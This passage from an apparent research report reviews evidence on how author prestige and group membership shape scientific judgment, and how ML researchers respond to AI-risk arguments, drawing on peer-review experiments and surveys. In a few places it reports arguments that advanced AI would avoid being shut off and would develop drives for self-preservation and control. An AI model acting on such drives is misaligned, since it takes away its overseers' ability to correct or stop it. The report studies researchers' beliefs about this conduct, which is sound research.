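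Professional training probably protects people's judgment of only some parts of an AI risk claim. Richard Redding and Dickon Reppucci found a similar split in an earlier study that asked judges about evidence on whether the death penalty deters crime. The judges' politics did not affect whether they would admit the evidence in court, but did affect whether they thought the death penalty was constitutional, which is partly a moral question. ML researchers might similarly agree that an experiment on deception is sound, yet disagree along group lines about what it implies for far more capable systems or whether anyone should slow down.

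A colleague's opinion deserves more weight than a philosopher's on whether an experiment was sound, but not necessarily on how governments would react to the result.

Even on technical questions, training may not protect against bias if giving the expected answer has become a mark of competence. Mahoney's referees were judging a question at the centre of their expertise, and the problem was that behaviourists were supposed to know the answer already. If ML researchers think that only someone who misunderstands neural networks would worry about a model having its own goals, a colleague who does worry risks looking incompetent. At an AI safety organisation, a researcher could look incompetent for not worrying. Political topics carry less of this risk, because an ML researcher can hold unusual views on regulation without anyone questioning her technical skill.

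Mahoney's accident suggests a way to test this. An experimenter could send some ML researchers a paper on deceptive behaviour in AI models, with either an alarming or a reassuring result and the same arithmetic error in both versions. Other researchers would get a paper with a similar error on an uncontroversial subject, such as a faster training method, with either an expected or a surprising result. If researchers look harder for errors only because a result surprises them, they should look equally hard at equally surprising results on both subjects. If they looked harder at unwelcome news about AI risk than at an equally surprising result about training speed, that would be evidence of something beyond ordinary scepticism.

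## How author names affect scientific judgment

Mahoney and Koehler asked scientists to evaluate studies with the same methods but different results. Other researchers have given scientists the same text and changed only the author's name. Many were looking for status bias, the tendency to judge the same work more favourably because its author is prominent.

### A mainstream name, another name or none

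In Javdani and Chang's experiment, attributing statements to a less mainstream name lowered economists' agreement by 0.22 SD (given earlier as "roughly 0.25"). Economists who saw the same statements with no author agreed even less, with ratings 0.41 points (0.35 SD) lower on the five-point scale than those of economists who saw a mainstream name.

This differs from Kumkale and Albarracín's finding that a credible source is barely more persuasive than no source. Perhaps economists don't presume that an unnamed author is credible. But Javdani and Chang also told the no-name group that the statements came from scholars in economics, and explained that they had left out the names so that people would judge only the content. That reminder, which the other participants didn't get, may have made the no-name group more critical.

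The authors came in pairs, one more mainstream than the other, and participants saw one name from each pair. On property law they saw either John Stuart Mill or Friedrich Engels, and on the fairness of capitalism either Larry Summers, a former president of Harvard, or Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister. Most names came with an affiliation and a book title to make the author's leanings obvious. The less mainstream name lowered agreement with 12 of the 15 statements. Some pairs were odd, such as the one that used Paul Krugman, a Nobel laureate, as the less mainstream alternative to the Harvard economist Dani Rodrik, and Krugman's name did not lower agreement.

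When participants were asked afterwards how one should decide to reject an argument, 82% chose its substance alone, and about 18% would also consider the author's views. Yet the less mainstream names lowered agreement by almost the same amount in both groups (0.22 and 0.20 SD). An ML researcher who sincerely says she judges arguments on their merits could be just as susceptible to names as a colleague who admits to checking the author first.

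Javdani and Chang roughly estimate that only 15% of the people invited took part, and their results cover only those who finished the survey. This matters more for the size of the effect in the whole profession than for whether it exists, because participants saw randomly assigned names.

### Three tests for bias

A truth-seeking economist could have good reasons to trust some authors more than others. In the 2019 version of their paper, Javdani and Chang proposed three tests to distinguish this trust (unbiased updating under Bayes' rule) from bias. They concluded that the results all pointed to bias, but none of the tests is decisive.

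The researchers first looked at how confident participants were in their ratings. They argued that if mainstream authors really are more reliable, people who see a mainstream name have better information and should be more confident. Changing or removing the name altered confidence by no more than 0.02 points on a five-point scale.

Good information makes people surer only if it agrees with what they already think. Suppose seeing a mainstream author's name should triple a reader's odds that a statement is true. A reader who gave the statement a 50% chance will now give it 75% and feel more confident. A reader who gave it 25% will now give it 50%, which is as unsure as possible. With equal numbers of both kinds of reader, average confidence won't change, though all of them have updated correctly.

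The next test compared specialists with other economists. Specialists know more about the subject, so if they are unbiased they should rely less on the author's name. But the less mainstream name lowered agreement by 0.23 SD among specialists and 0.21 SD among the rest. However, the specialists were only 0.12 SD more confident than the others to begin with, so they may not have known much more about such broad statements. Javdani and Chang also allow that bias could make the effect on specialists either similar or larger, so only a clearly smaller effect would have counted against their bias explanation.

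Another of Javdani and Chang's results looks more like unbiased updating. Participants read a statement about the gender gap in economics, attributed to either Carmen Reinhart, a Harvard economist, or Diane Elson, a left-wing economist and sociologist. Elson's name lowered men's agreement by 0.18 points and had no effect on women's. Javdani and Chang suggest that women put ideology aside because the issue affects them personally. But women in economics also have first-hand evidence about the issue, and people with good evidence of their own have less need to rely on the source.

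They considered the last test, on politics, perhaps the most important. The less mainstream authors were mostly to the left of the mainstream ones. The table shows how much agreement fell, in standard deviations (SD), compared with agreement under a mainstream name.

| Participant's politics | Less mainstream name | No name |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Left | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Centre | 0.28 | 0.40 |
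| Right | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Far right | 0.36 | 0.39 |

Javdani and Chang argue that an author's real credibility can't depend on the reader's politics, so the pattern in the middle column must come from ideology. Removing the name had a similar effect across the political range, which they attribute to deference to authority. Economists on the far right reacted most to a less mainstream name, although 87% of them said only content should count, compared with 74% on the far left.

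Readers can reasonably differ in how credible they judge an author to be, even though the author's actual credibility is the same for all of them. For example, an economist who has concluded that Marxist economics fails has reason to expect Marxists to be wrong more often. He may have reached that conclusion through bias, but the experiment can't show how he reached it. The author's name may also have changed how participants interpreted a statement, as it did for Asch's students.

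The choice of statements creates a further problem. Javdani and Chang chose mostly statements that challenge mainstream economics, because they expected these to provoke ideological reactions. But there is good reason to believe a mainstream economist who criticises mainstream economics, since he is speaking against expectation. Agreement dropped most, by about half a standard deviation, on the statement most critical of the field's methods, when the name changed from the Nobel laureate Ronald Coase to William Milberg of the New School, a centre of unorthodox economics.

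The same result could be an intergroup sensitivity effect, with economists accepting criticism of their field more readily from one of their own. Testing statements that defend mainstream economics would help to separate these explanations. Economists who prefer mainstream authors out of loyalty should still prefer them when judging these statements, while those who are persuaded by people arguing against their expected position should find the defence more convincing from an unorthodox economist.

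The experiment therefore shows that names influence economists who believe they ignore them, but not how much of this influence is bias. The abstract of the version Javdani and Chang published in 2023 still reports clear evidence of ideological bias, but no longer mentions Bayesian updating.

### Do economists learn it?

*Manufacturing 'Economics' Minds* (Javdani and Chang, 2025) reports a later experiment with 2,735 economics students from 10 countries. Agreement again fell when the researchers removed a mainstream author's name or replaced it with a less mainstream one. The bias against less mainstream authors was more than twice as large among PhD students as among undergraduates and master's students.

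PhD students were also the most likely to say they judged arguments only on substance. According to a summary by LISER, a research institute in Luxembourg, 76% of them endorsed this principle, compared with 62% of master's students and 55% of undergraduates.

Javdani and Chang suggest that training in mainstream economics may strengthen the bias, or that students uncomfortable with the mainstream may be less likely to start a PhD. Another possibility is that PhD students recognise more of the names. A first-year student who has never heard of an unorthodox economist has little reason to react to his name. If recognition explains much of the difference, names should matter most to the people who know a field best, for good or bad reasons.

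### A Nobel laureate and his co-author

A bad review can keep a paper out of a journal, while disagreeing with a quotation in an online survey does the quoted author no harm. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, tested reviewers with a real finance paper by two members of their own team. Vernon Smith had won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations. Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42 citations. Both worked at Chapman University, so their employer's reputation could not explain any difference in the reviews.

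The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Among those who replied, 38.5% agreed when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named no author and 28.5% when it named Inoua.

People who agree to review a laureate's paper may differ from those who agree to review an unknown author's. Huber and colleagues therefore based their main comparison only on the 313 reports from reviewers who had accepted an invitation that named no author. These reviewers then received a manuscript that listed Inoua, Smith or no one as the author. The table shows their recommendations.

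| Author on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

Compared with no name, Smith's prominent name reduced recommendations to reject by about 26 percentage points, while Inoua's obscure name increased them by about 17. The first round of review matters a great deal at this journal, because it eventually publishes 93% of the papers for which it requests revisions in that round.

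Some of this could be reasonable, because a reviewer can't see whether the authors checked their calculations or left out inconvenient results, and a long record of good work is evidence of care. But reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the novelty of the information, the support for the conclusions and the suitability of the figures and tables more highly. They could judge all of these from the manuscript, which was otherwise identical. Huber and colleagues compare the result to the halo effect, in which a good impression of a person leads people to assume other good qualities they haven't assessed.

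The experiment used one paper and an extreme contrast, in a field where Smith is famous. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Association between author metadata and acceptance* that it is unclear how far the result extends to other papers or fields.

Inoua's disadvantage might also be smaller in practice. Reviewers who agreed to review after seeing his name in the invitation were milder than those who had accepted an anonymous invitation. With these reviewers, the paper did not do significantly worse under his name than under no name, though Smith's advantage remained. An obscure author may thus find fewer willing readers, but those readers may be more sympathetic than average.

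### Famous authors in computer science

For ML researchers, the closest evidence comes from computer science conferences, which publish much of the field's work. Reviewers see the authors' names in single-blind review but not in double-blind review, and authors don't see the reviewers' names in either.

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports an experiment at a conference on web search and data mining, in which two of each paper's four reviewers saw the authors' names and two did not. Seeing a famous author's name multiplied the odds that a reviewer would recommend acceptance by 1.63. The multiplier was 1.58 for authors from a top university and 2.10 for those from a top company.

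If a paper had an even chance of a favourable recommendation from a reviewer who didn't know who wrote it, these multipliers would raise the chance to 62% for a famous author, 61% for a top university and 68% for a top company. Smith's name had a much larger effect, multiplying the odds of a recommendation to accept or make only minor revisions by about 4.6 compared with no name.

Names also affected which papers reviewers wanted to read. At WSDM, where reviewers bid for the papers they would like to review, those who could see authors' names bid for 22% fewer papers and preferred papers from top institutions. An argument about AI risk from an unfamiliar author could likewise fail because few ML researchers start reading it.

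In *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review*, Shah (2023) calls the WSDM trial perhaps the best-known experiment of its kind in computer science, but also cites a paper that raises concerns about the trial's design and statistical methods.

A natural experiment among internet engineers also suggests that author names affect judgment. *The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors' identities* (Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2023) describes Simcoe and Waguespack's study of proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the internet's technical standards. Announcements of the proposals sometimes hid an author's name behind "et al." A proposal was significantly less likely to be published when the hidden name was high-status than when it was low-status. Simcoe and Waguespack estimated that these status signals explained up to three quarters of the gap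 in publication rates between authors.

### When a machine learning conference hid the names

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading ML conference, switched from single-blind to double-blind review in 2018. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (Sun, Barry Danfa and Teplitskiy, 2021) used this change to study status bias with data on 5,027 submissions from 2017 to 2020. The study measured a paper's prestige by how often other researchers had cited its authors, on average.

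The researchers divided each year's papers into thirds by prestige. Between 2017 and 2018, the average scores of the most prestigious third fell significantly (p = 0.0035), while the scores of the other two thirds did not. Between 2018 and 2019, when reviewers saw no names in either year, no group's scores changed significantly.

Acceptances did not change significantly. Sun and colleagues suggest that many papers by prestigious authors were good enough to be accepted without the extra points. About half of all submissions in those years counted as accepted, because the researchers included papers that the conference had only invited to a workshop.

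They also ran a linear test, which assumes that scores rise steadily with prestige, on 2,814 papers from 2017 to 2019 and found no significant effect of hiding the names. In 2017, the most prestigious papers scored about 0.92 points higher than the least prestigious on a ten-point scale. Hiding the names reduced this gap by an estimated 0.10 points, with a margin of error of about 0.45. Double-blind review could therefore have removed more than half of the gap or widened it.

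Sun and colleagues argue that a linear test can miss an effect limited to the most prestigious authors. That is possible, but a significant fall in one group's scores and a non-significant fall in another's do not show that the first fall was larger. Their linear estimates suggest that scores fell at every level of prestige in 2018, by about 0.30 points at the top and 0.20 at the bottom, so reviewers may simply have been stricter that year. The policy change was also not randomised, and it could have affected who submitted papers.

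Other analyses of ICLR have produced conflicting results. Shah cites one that used the same change in policy and found a bias in favour of top-ranked institutions. Chen and colleagues studied the later stage when area chairs (senior researchers who weigh the reviews) make the final decision. They matched similar papers from a pool of 5,313 with borderline scores. The odds of acceptance for papers from highly ranked institutions were 0.82 times those for their matches (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.00). Some area chairs may be correcting for reviewers who were too generous to famous laboratories, but the evidence for any effect at this stage is weak.

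Reviewers also disagreed more with each other after ICLR hid the names. Sun and colleagues suspected that a name gives reviewers a shared cue, and that without it they have to rely on the paper's contents, which are harder to assess. If so, three reviewers who all praise a famous author's paper have not given three independent opinions. The same applies to ML researchers who all take an AI risk claim seriously because Hinton made it, or all dismiss one because LeCun dismissed it.

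Showing reviewers author names might have benefits too. Papers that ICLR rejected in 2018, under double-blind review, later received fewer citations than those it rejected in 2017, which could mean that these reviewers were better at spotting weak work. But Sun and colleagues also consider that reviewers might be harsher on novel work when they can't see who wrote it, because a respected author can no longer rely on her reputation to get a risky idea taken seriously. New ideas often take longer to attract citations, so rejecting more of them could produce the same pattern.

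### Showing the name after the review

Another computer science conference, Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science, tried a compromise in 2023. Reviewers submitted their reviews without seeing the authors' names, then saw the names and could change what they had written. This resembles Little and Nunnari's order test.

Shah analysed 451 reviews by people who had not seen any other review of the paper. Only 32 scores (7.1%) changed after reviewers saw the authors' names, and scores for papers from highly ranked institutions did not rise significantly. Some reviewers had already known or guessed who the authors were, but the rate was about the same among reviews by people who had no idea (19 of 254, or 7.5%).

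If a name is useful evidence about a paper's quality, it should still be useful after the reviewer has read the paper. Few scores changed when reviewers saw the names after finishing their reviews, which is weak evidence that names influence scores mainly by affecting how people read. No comparison group saw the names from the start. Reviewers may also have kept their scores because they knew somebody would analyse their changes, or because revising a finished review takes effort. Theoretical papers consist largely of proofs, so a careful reviewer may also have had little left to learn from the author's reputation.

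Shah lists several reasons computer scientists give for wanting to know who wrote a paper. Knowing would give them more confidence in proofs that are hard to verify and in "wacky ideas", and it would let them look harder at work by people with a history of bad science. Many ML researchers would consider an argument that AI could end humanity both unusual and hard to verify, so by this reasoning they should want to know who wrote it.

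### How large is the effect in ordinary review?

Few papers have a Nobel laureate among their authors. Smirnova and colleagues studied more ordinary ones, using 156,015 submissions to 57 physical science journals from IOP Publishing. Between November 2020 and December 2021, the publisher began encouraging, but not requiring, authors to remove their names from their manuscripts. Journals adopted the policy at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had already changed with those that had not.

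They sorted papers by the first author's citation count. For first authors with no citations, the policy increased positive reviews by 2.4% and acceptances by 5.6%. For those with 1 to 100 citations, it reduced positive reviews by 1.8% and acceptances by 4.6%. For more cited authors, the reductions were smaller and not statistically significant.

These effects are much smaller than the one in Huber and colleagues' experiment, but they are averages over all papers, and Shah reports that authors anonymised only 22% of papers under the policy. Hiding the names on every paper would probably have had a larger effect.

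Chance disagreements between reviewers can matter as much as author names. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* reports a field experiment in which 530 conference submissions were reviewed both with and without author names. Reviewers who saw the names favoured submissions with more senior co-authors, but only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under both systems, partly because the ratings were noisy.

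### Prestige is different from membership

These studies are good evidence that scientists judge the same work more favourably when its listed author is prominent in their field. The size of the advantage varies widely, from a few percent in physics journals to the much larger gap between Smith and Inoua. In machine learning, the evidence that reviewers favour prestigious authors is mixed.

None of this evidence directly shows how scientists treat outsiders. Inoua was obscure, but he was an economist writing for a finance journal. A little-known author at ICLR has usually done technical work in machine learning. Reviewers may doubt such authors' ability, but they have no reason to see them as outsiders. A philosopher who writes about AI risk may be an outsider with little prestige, whereas a Nobel laureate in physics is an outsider with a great deal of it.

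Javdani and Chang's first experiment comes closest to a test, as three of its less mainstream authors were famous scholars from other disciplines. Participants agreed less with a statement about what a market economy depends on when its named author was the political philosopher Michael Sandel instead of the economist Amartya Sen. They also agreed less with a statement about why economic models predict badly when its named author was the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer instead of the behavioural economist Richard Thaler. Agreement did not fall when Sigmund Freud replaced Friedrich Hayek as the named author of a statement about the role of non-rational impulses in reasoning.

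Javdani and Chang suggest that the ideological distance between Hayek and Freud was too small to provoke a reaction. A simpler explanation is that economists consider Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, qualified to discuss irrational impulses. If so, outsiders may lose little credibility when they speak on a subject the audience accepts as theirs. But three pairs are too few to establish this, and the authors in each pair differed in more than their discipline.

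The peer-review studies also didn't measure persuasion directly, since a reviewer can recommend a paper because it is well made without believing its conclusion.

To separate the effect of prestige from that of membership in the field, an experimenter would need to attribute the same text to at least four authors: a famous and an obscure member, and a famous and an obscure outsider. If readers rated the text higher under the obscure member's name than under the equally obscure outsider's, prestige could not explain the difference, but readers might still have assumed that the member knew more about the subject.

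## How ML researchers have responded to AI risk claims

The direct evidence about how ML researchers respond to AI risk claims comes from less controlled studies, where they rated essays, talked to somebody about AI risk or filled in a questionnaire. None of these studies varied only the speaker, but they show what ML researchers believe and which approaches they have received well.

### Four texts and no clear change

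Field came closest to an experiment, because he let chance decide which text each participant read. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading ML conference, and about one in ten responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", spent up to five minutes on a reading and then rated the statements again. The texts were:

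- "Of Myths and Moonshine" by Stuart Russell, which summarises the worry that advanced AI will pursue goals people didn't intend.
- "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, which is mostly about other technologies.
- "Situational Awareness" by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, which describes a dramatic near future.
- A WIRED article by the journalist Will Knight about preventing malicious uses of AI. It mentions neither human-level AI nor extinction, so it served as the baseline.

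Russell's text got the highest ratings, but none of the texts changed beliefs enough for such a small survey to detect. Participants did end up slightly more worried about catastrophe. Aschenbrenner's scenario got much the same response as the WIRED article.

Field suspects that experts have settled worldviews and may be defensive about them. That is possible, but five minutes is not long to reconsider a question about the future of one's field, and some participants had probably already taken Russell's argument into account.

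Some participants also explained what they found implausible. One complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another said that anyone who could predict the future by extending a graph would be rich from the stock market. The source of an argument may have influenced these participants even though their comments only address the arguments. The economists in Javdani and Chang's experiment said they judged arguments on substance, but the names attached to the arguments still influenced them.

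### How much ML researchers know about AI safety

Field also asked participants how well they knew four concepts from AI safety.

| Concept | Had at most heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem (making AI pursue human values and interests) | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than people) | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
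| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed) | 77% | 8% |

The table shows that 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Field's abstract mistakenly says that only 21% had heard of it. At least 37% knew a little about it, and an unknown number of the others had heard the term.

Participants who knew these concepts tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. If so, an ML researcher may dismiss a warning mainly because she has never heard the case for it, rather than out of loyalty to the field.

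But the correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The roughly ten safety researchers in the sample, who know the concepts and worry a great deal, could have produced much of this correlation by themselves. The worry may also have come first, since worried people have more reason to read about safety. The same problem affects *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, which found in data from a larger 2022 survey that researchers who had thought more about human-level AI considered it more dangerous.

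Researchers may also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Most of Field's participants were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, but 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Similarly, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, though many of them presumably use it every week. It is the textbook name for choosing a model that makes the fewest errors on its training data.

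Participants' opinions formed two clusters. Some people saw AI as a tool that its users can control, while others expected it to become an uncontrollable agent. Field adds that the online debate has started to turn tribal, with name-calling such as "doomer" and "accelerationist". Kahan's theory applies only if opinions signal which group a person belongs to in this way. The clusters alone don't show that they do, because the opinions also support each other logically. For example, someone who thinks that people can always switch AI off has good reason to think that the risk of catastrophe is overstated.

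### Which texts ML researchers liked

In an earlier pilot study, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) asked randomly selected authors from three big ML conferences to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. Participants rated how much they liked and agreed with each one, and how informative it was, on seven-point scales. Each introduction received 28 to 30 ratings, mostly from the same people. The table lists the introductions from most to least preferred.

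| Text | Author in 2022 |
|---|---|
| "More Is Different for AI" | Jacob Steinhardt, ML professor |
| "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" (talk) | Vael Gates, who ran the study and is not an AI researcher |
| "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" | Sam Bowman, professor working on language models |
| "Frequent Arguments About Alignment" | John Schulman, ML researcher and co-founder of OpenAI |
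| "Of Myths and Moonshine" | Stuart Russell, AI professor |
| "Current Work in AI Alignment" (talk) | Paul Christiano, alignment researcher |
| "Why Alignment Could Be Hard with Modern Deep Learning" | Ajeya Cotra, analyst at a grant-making foundation |
| "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" (talk) | Joe Carlsmith, philosopher |

Gates and Burns concluded that ML researchers prefer technical material written for them, usually by other ML researchers, to philosophical material. The talks and essays by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith ranked last, though Gates and Burns noted that people already worried about AI risk tended to admire them. In their written comments, participants asked to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence. They disliked speculation, philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear.

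At least some of these ML researchers said they wanted to hear from peers, whereas the economists claimed that names didn't matter to them. A preference for peers may be more respectable in machine learning than in economics, or it may be easier to admit when nobody asks about it directly.

The ranking depends heavily on which texts people compared. Russell's essay came fifth here but first in Field's survey, where it was compared with an old essay about other technologies, a dramatic forecast and a news article. Participants also saw the material in a fixed order, with Carlsmith's talk right after Steinhardt's posts. Carlsmith's philosophical argument about catastrophe may have sounded more speculative after a computer scientist's cautious observations than it would have on its own.

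### Author, style and thesis

Steinhardt, at the top of the ranking, and Carlsmith, at the bottom, differ in at least three ways. Steinhardt is an ML researcher who writes in the field's own style, and his posts in the study hardly argue for existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). Carlsmith is a philosopher who argues philosophically, and existential risk is his whole subject. Participants may have preferred Steinhardt because of who he is, how he writes or what he was asking them to believe. The study could have separated the first explanation from the other two by putting Steinhardt's name on Carlsmith's argument.

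The third explanation deserves particular attention because the study measured how much participants liked and agreed with the texts, not whether they changed their minds about AI risk. A text could score highest by leaving out the claim that people find hardest to accept.

Gates's talk is the best evidence in the study against a simple preference for peers. Gates was not an AI researcher and talked about alignment and existential risk throughout, yet came close to the top. But Gates was reporting what other ML researchers had said in interviews, so the audience was hearing from its peers indirectly. Participants also knew that Gates was running the study, which could have made them more polite. (Gates thought this made little difference, since they criticised the material freely.)

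Christiano had done influential technical work on training AI systems with human feedback, so many ML researchers would have considered him a peer, but his talk ranked below Russell's essay and Gates's talk. Technical credentials evidently didn't guarantee a high rating, though with fewer than 30 readers per text, small differences in rank mean little.

### Conversations

Unlike an essay, a person can respond to objections. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them from lists of submissions to two ML conferences. Gates asked whether advanced AI was coming and presented two arguments that it could be dangerous. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and the second was that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off.

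The researchers were divided over both arguments. Those who rejected them often said that developers would catch problems in testing, that nobody would design a system's objective so badly, or that the normal course of AI research would solve the problem. When Gates followed up five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

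These numbers are impressive for a single conversation with someone from outside the field, and they are some evidence that ML researchers will engage with an outsider who listens. But beliefs about AI changed for many reasons during 2022, and the study had no comparison group. The researchers also reported their own changes to the person who had interviewed them, and "a lasting effect on beliefs" could mean anything from a new interest in the subject to a firmer conviction that the worry is misplaced.

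Gates also asked 58 of the participants whether they had changed their mind about anything during the interview, and 24 said yes. However, Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds, so the proportion among all participants was probably lower.

Marius Hobbhahn talked to ML researchers as one of them, while he was a PhD student in machine learning at Tübingen. His *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022) describes between 100 and 200 conversations, ranging from short chats at a poster to invited talks. People were more open than he had expected. But they were less likely to take him seriously when he began with the risk of extinction, so he started with technical problems, such as how hard it is to understand what a neural network is doing. Extinction often still came up, typically after half an hour.

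PhD students and postdocs tended to ignore blog posts but took papers seriously, even ones that no journal had reviewed. They seem to have been responding to the source label, which suggests that the author follows the field's conventions, but they could instead have been responding to quality, since papers usually contain more careful arguments than blog posts.

Hobbhahn also found that Cotra's arguments usually worked well when he explained them in detail, but Cotra's essay came second to last in the pilot study. ML researchers may accept an argument more readily from a fellow researcher than from an analyst at a foundation, or the argument may work better in conversation, where they can ask about the steps they doubt. Hobbhahn was also judging his own success, and people are usually kinder in person than on a rating form.

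The senior people Hobbhahn spoke to were the most dismissive. His explanations include that professors' status depends on their current research, that they had little reason to defer to a student, and that they had lived through earlier waves of excitement about AI that came to nothing. Concern for status would be a motive to resist the argument, while the earlier disappointments would be a legitimate reason to doubt it. He spoke to only a handful of professors, but the 2022 survey also found that researchers with five years or less in the field saw greater risks than more experienced ones.

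Some of what people told Hobbhahn bears on whether the conditions for identity-protective cognition exist in machine learning. They said that working on AI safety was risky for an academic career, because it might be hard to publish and colleagues might not take them seriously. Dissent can therefore harm a career, though the risk falls mainly on those who change their research, since someone could worry about AI in private. The risk may also explain why people who agreed that the problem was serious rarely did anything about it. Hobbhahn eventually stopped trying to convert anybody and aimed only to explain why some researchers worry.

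Like Gates, he had no comparison group, and he relied on memory instead of a questionnaire. He thinks the conversations became easier over about three years, but can't say whether this was because AI had improved, because he had become better at explaining, or because people trusted him more once he was a PhD student.

### Before and after Hinton and Bengio

In 2023, two of the most respected people in machine learning began to warn the public about AI. Hinton left Google in May and said he wanted to speak freely about its dangers. Yoshua Bengio had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and LeCun. He put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Both men signed the *Statement on AI Risk*. If warnings from eminent peers strongly influence ML researchers,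 the researchers' opinions should have shifted that year.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, happened to survey ML researchers both before and after these events. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) compares the answers of 738 researchers in the summer of 2022 with those of 2,778 in October 2023. All had recently published at leading AI conferences or, for the 2023 survey, in one leading journal. Each participant answered only some of the questions.

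| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Chance that the argument for an "intelligence explosion" is broadly correct (median) | About even | About even |
| Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment (median) | 5% | 5% |

The argument in the second row is that AI systems doing nearly all research could speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. The researchers had come to expect advances in AI capabilities much sooner than before, but their typical estimate of the danger had not changed.

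As Grace (2022) noted in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, the forecast date had moved by only about two years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. It then moved by 13 years in little more than a year. The obvious cause is the release of ChatGPT and its successors, which researchers could try for themselves, and they evidently changed their minds when they saw what the systems could do.

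The stable median of 5% is only weak evidence that Hinton and Bengio failed to persuade their colleagues. People tend to answer in round numbers, so many researchers could revise their estimates without moving the median from 5% to the next popular answer, 10%. The 2023 mean was much higher, at 16.2%, according to figures in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. The two surveys questioned different people, and neither shows which researchers had heard the warnings. LeCun and others were publicly arguing the opposite at the same time, so their effects could have cancelled out.

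Still, the result makes it unlikely that eminent peers had a very large effect. If Hinton's and Bengio's warnings had doubled the typical ML researcher's risk estimate, and nothing had pushed the other way, the survey should have shown the increase.

Bengio's own case shows how slowly a peer can be persuaded. He has said that he knew the arguments for years but thought human-level AI was a long way off, and that he avoided the issue partly because he wanted to feel good about his work. ChatGPT changed his mind more than any particular messenger did. Wanting to feel good about one's work is a motive to resist a warning, but it differs slightly from the motive in Kahan's theory, in which people protect their standing with others. Bengio's explanation also relies on his memory of his own reasoning, and people are often wrong about why they believed something.

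### What surveys of AI researchers can show

AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still described the results as coming soon. Other surveys use different questions, and their results can look contradictory. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when researchers in one survey described their worries in their own words, existential risk was not among the ten most common. Only 3% were most worried about it.

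These answers are compatible with the AI Impacts results. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation or surveillance, which are already happening. She might think about extinction only when a questionnaire mentions it. In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people generally overstate those risks, so some participants must have believed both.

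Wording also affects the results within a single survey. Depending on how AI Impacts phrased the question in 2023, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. A campaigner can quote a real survey to say that half of AI researchers see a serious risk, and a sceptic can quote one to say that hardly any are worried.

Some researchers also react to the people asking. In 2023, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take a survey, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he declined after reading the questions because he thought many were written from the perspective of people who expect AI to end in disaster. He argued that asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI poses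 an existential threat.

Dietterich's refusal is a recorded case of a senior peer turning down a request because of where it seemed to come from. If many others did the same, the survey would overestimate the field's concern. Grace and colleagues checked for this and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This suggests that differences between, say, countries or career stages didn't skew the results much, but it can't rule out that sceptics in every group were more likely to ignore the invitation.

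ML researchers also seem more uncertain the better they know the technology. Tech Brew (2025) quotes researchers who surveyed the field and found more uncertainty among those closest to the technology than in the public debate, which they summed up as "distance lends enchantment". An ML researcher who is unsure may be easier to persuade than one who has taken a side, but may also have more reason to distrust anyone who sounds certain.

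People who come to hear about AI risk are often already convinced. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard University, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was around 50%, ten times the median among ML researchers in 2023. The two groups answered slightly different questions, more than two years apart. Even so, a speaker who judges her arguments by how such an audience receives them will learn little about how ML researchers would respond.

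### Warnings from inside the AI companies

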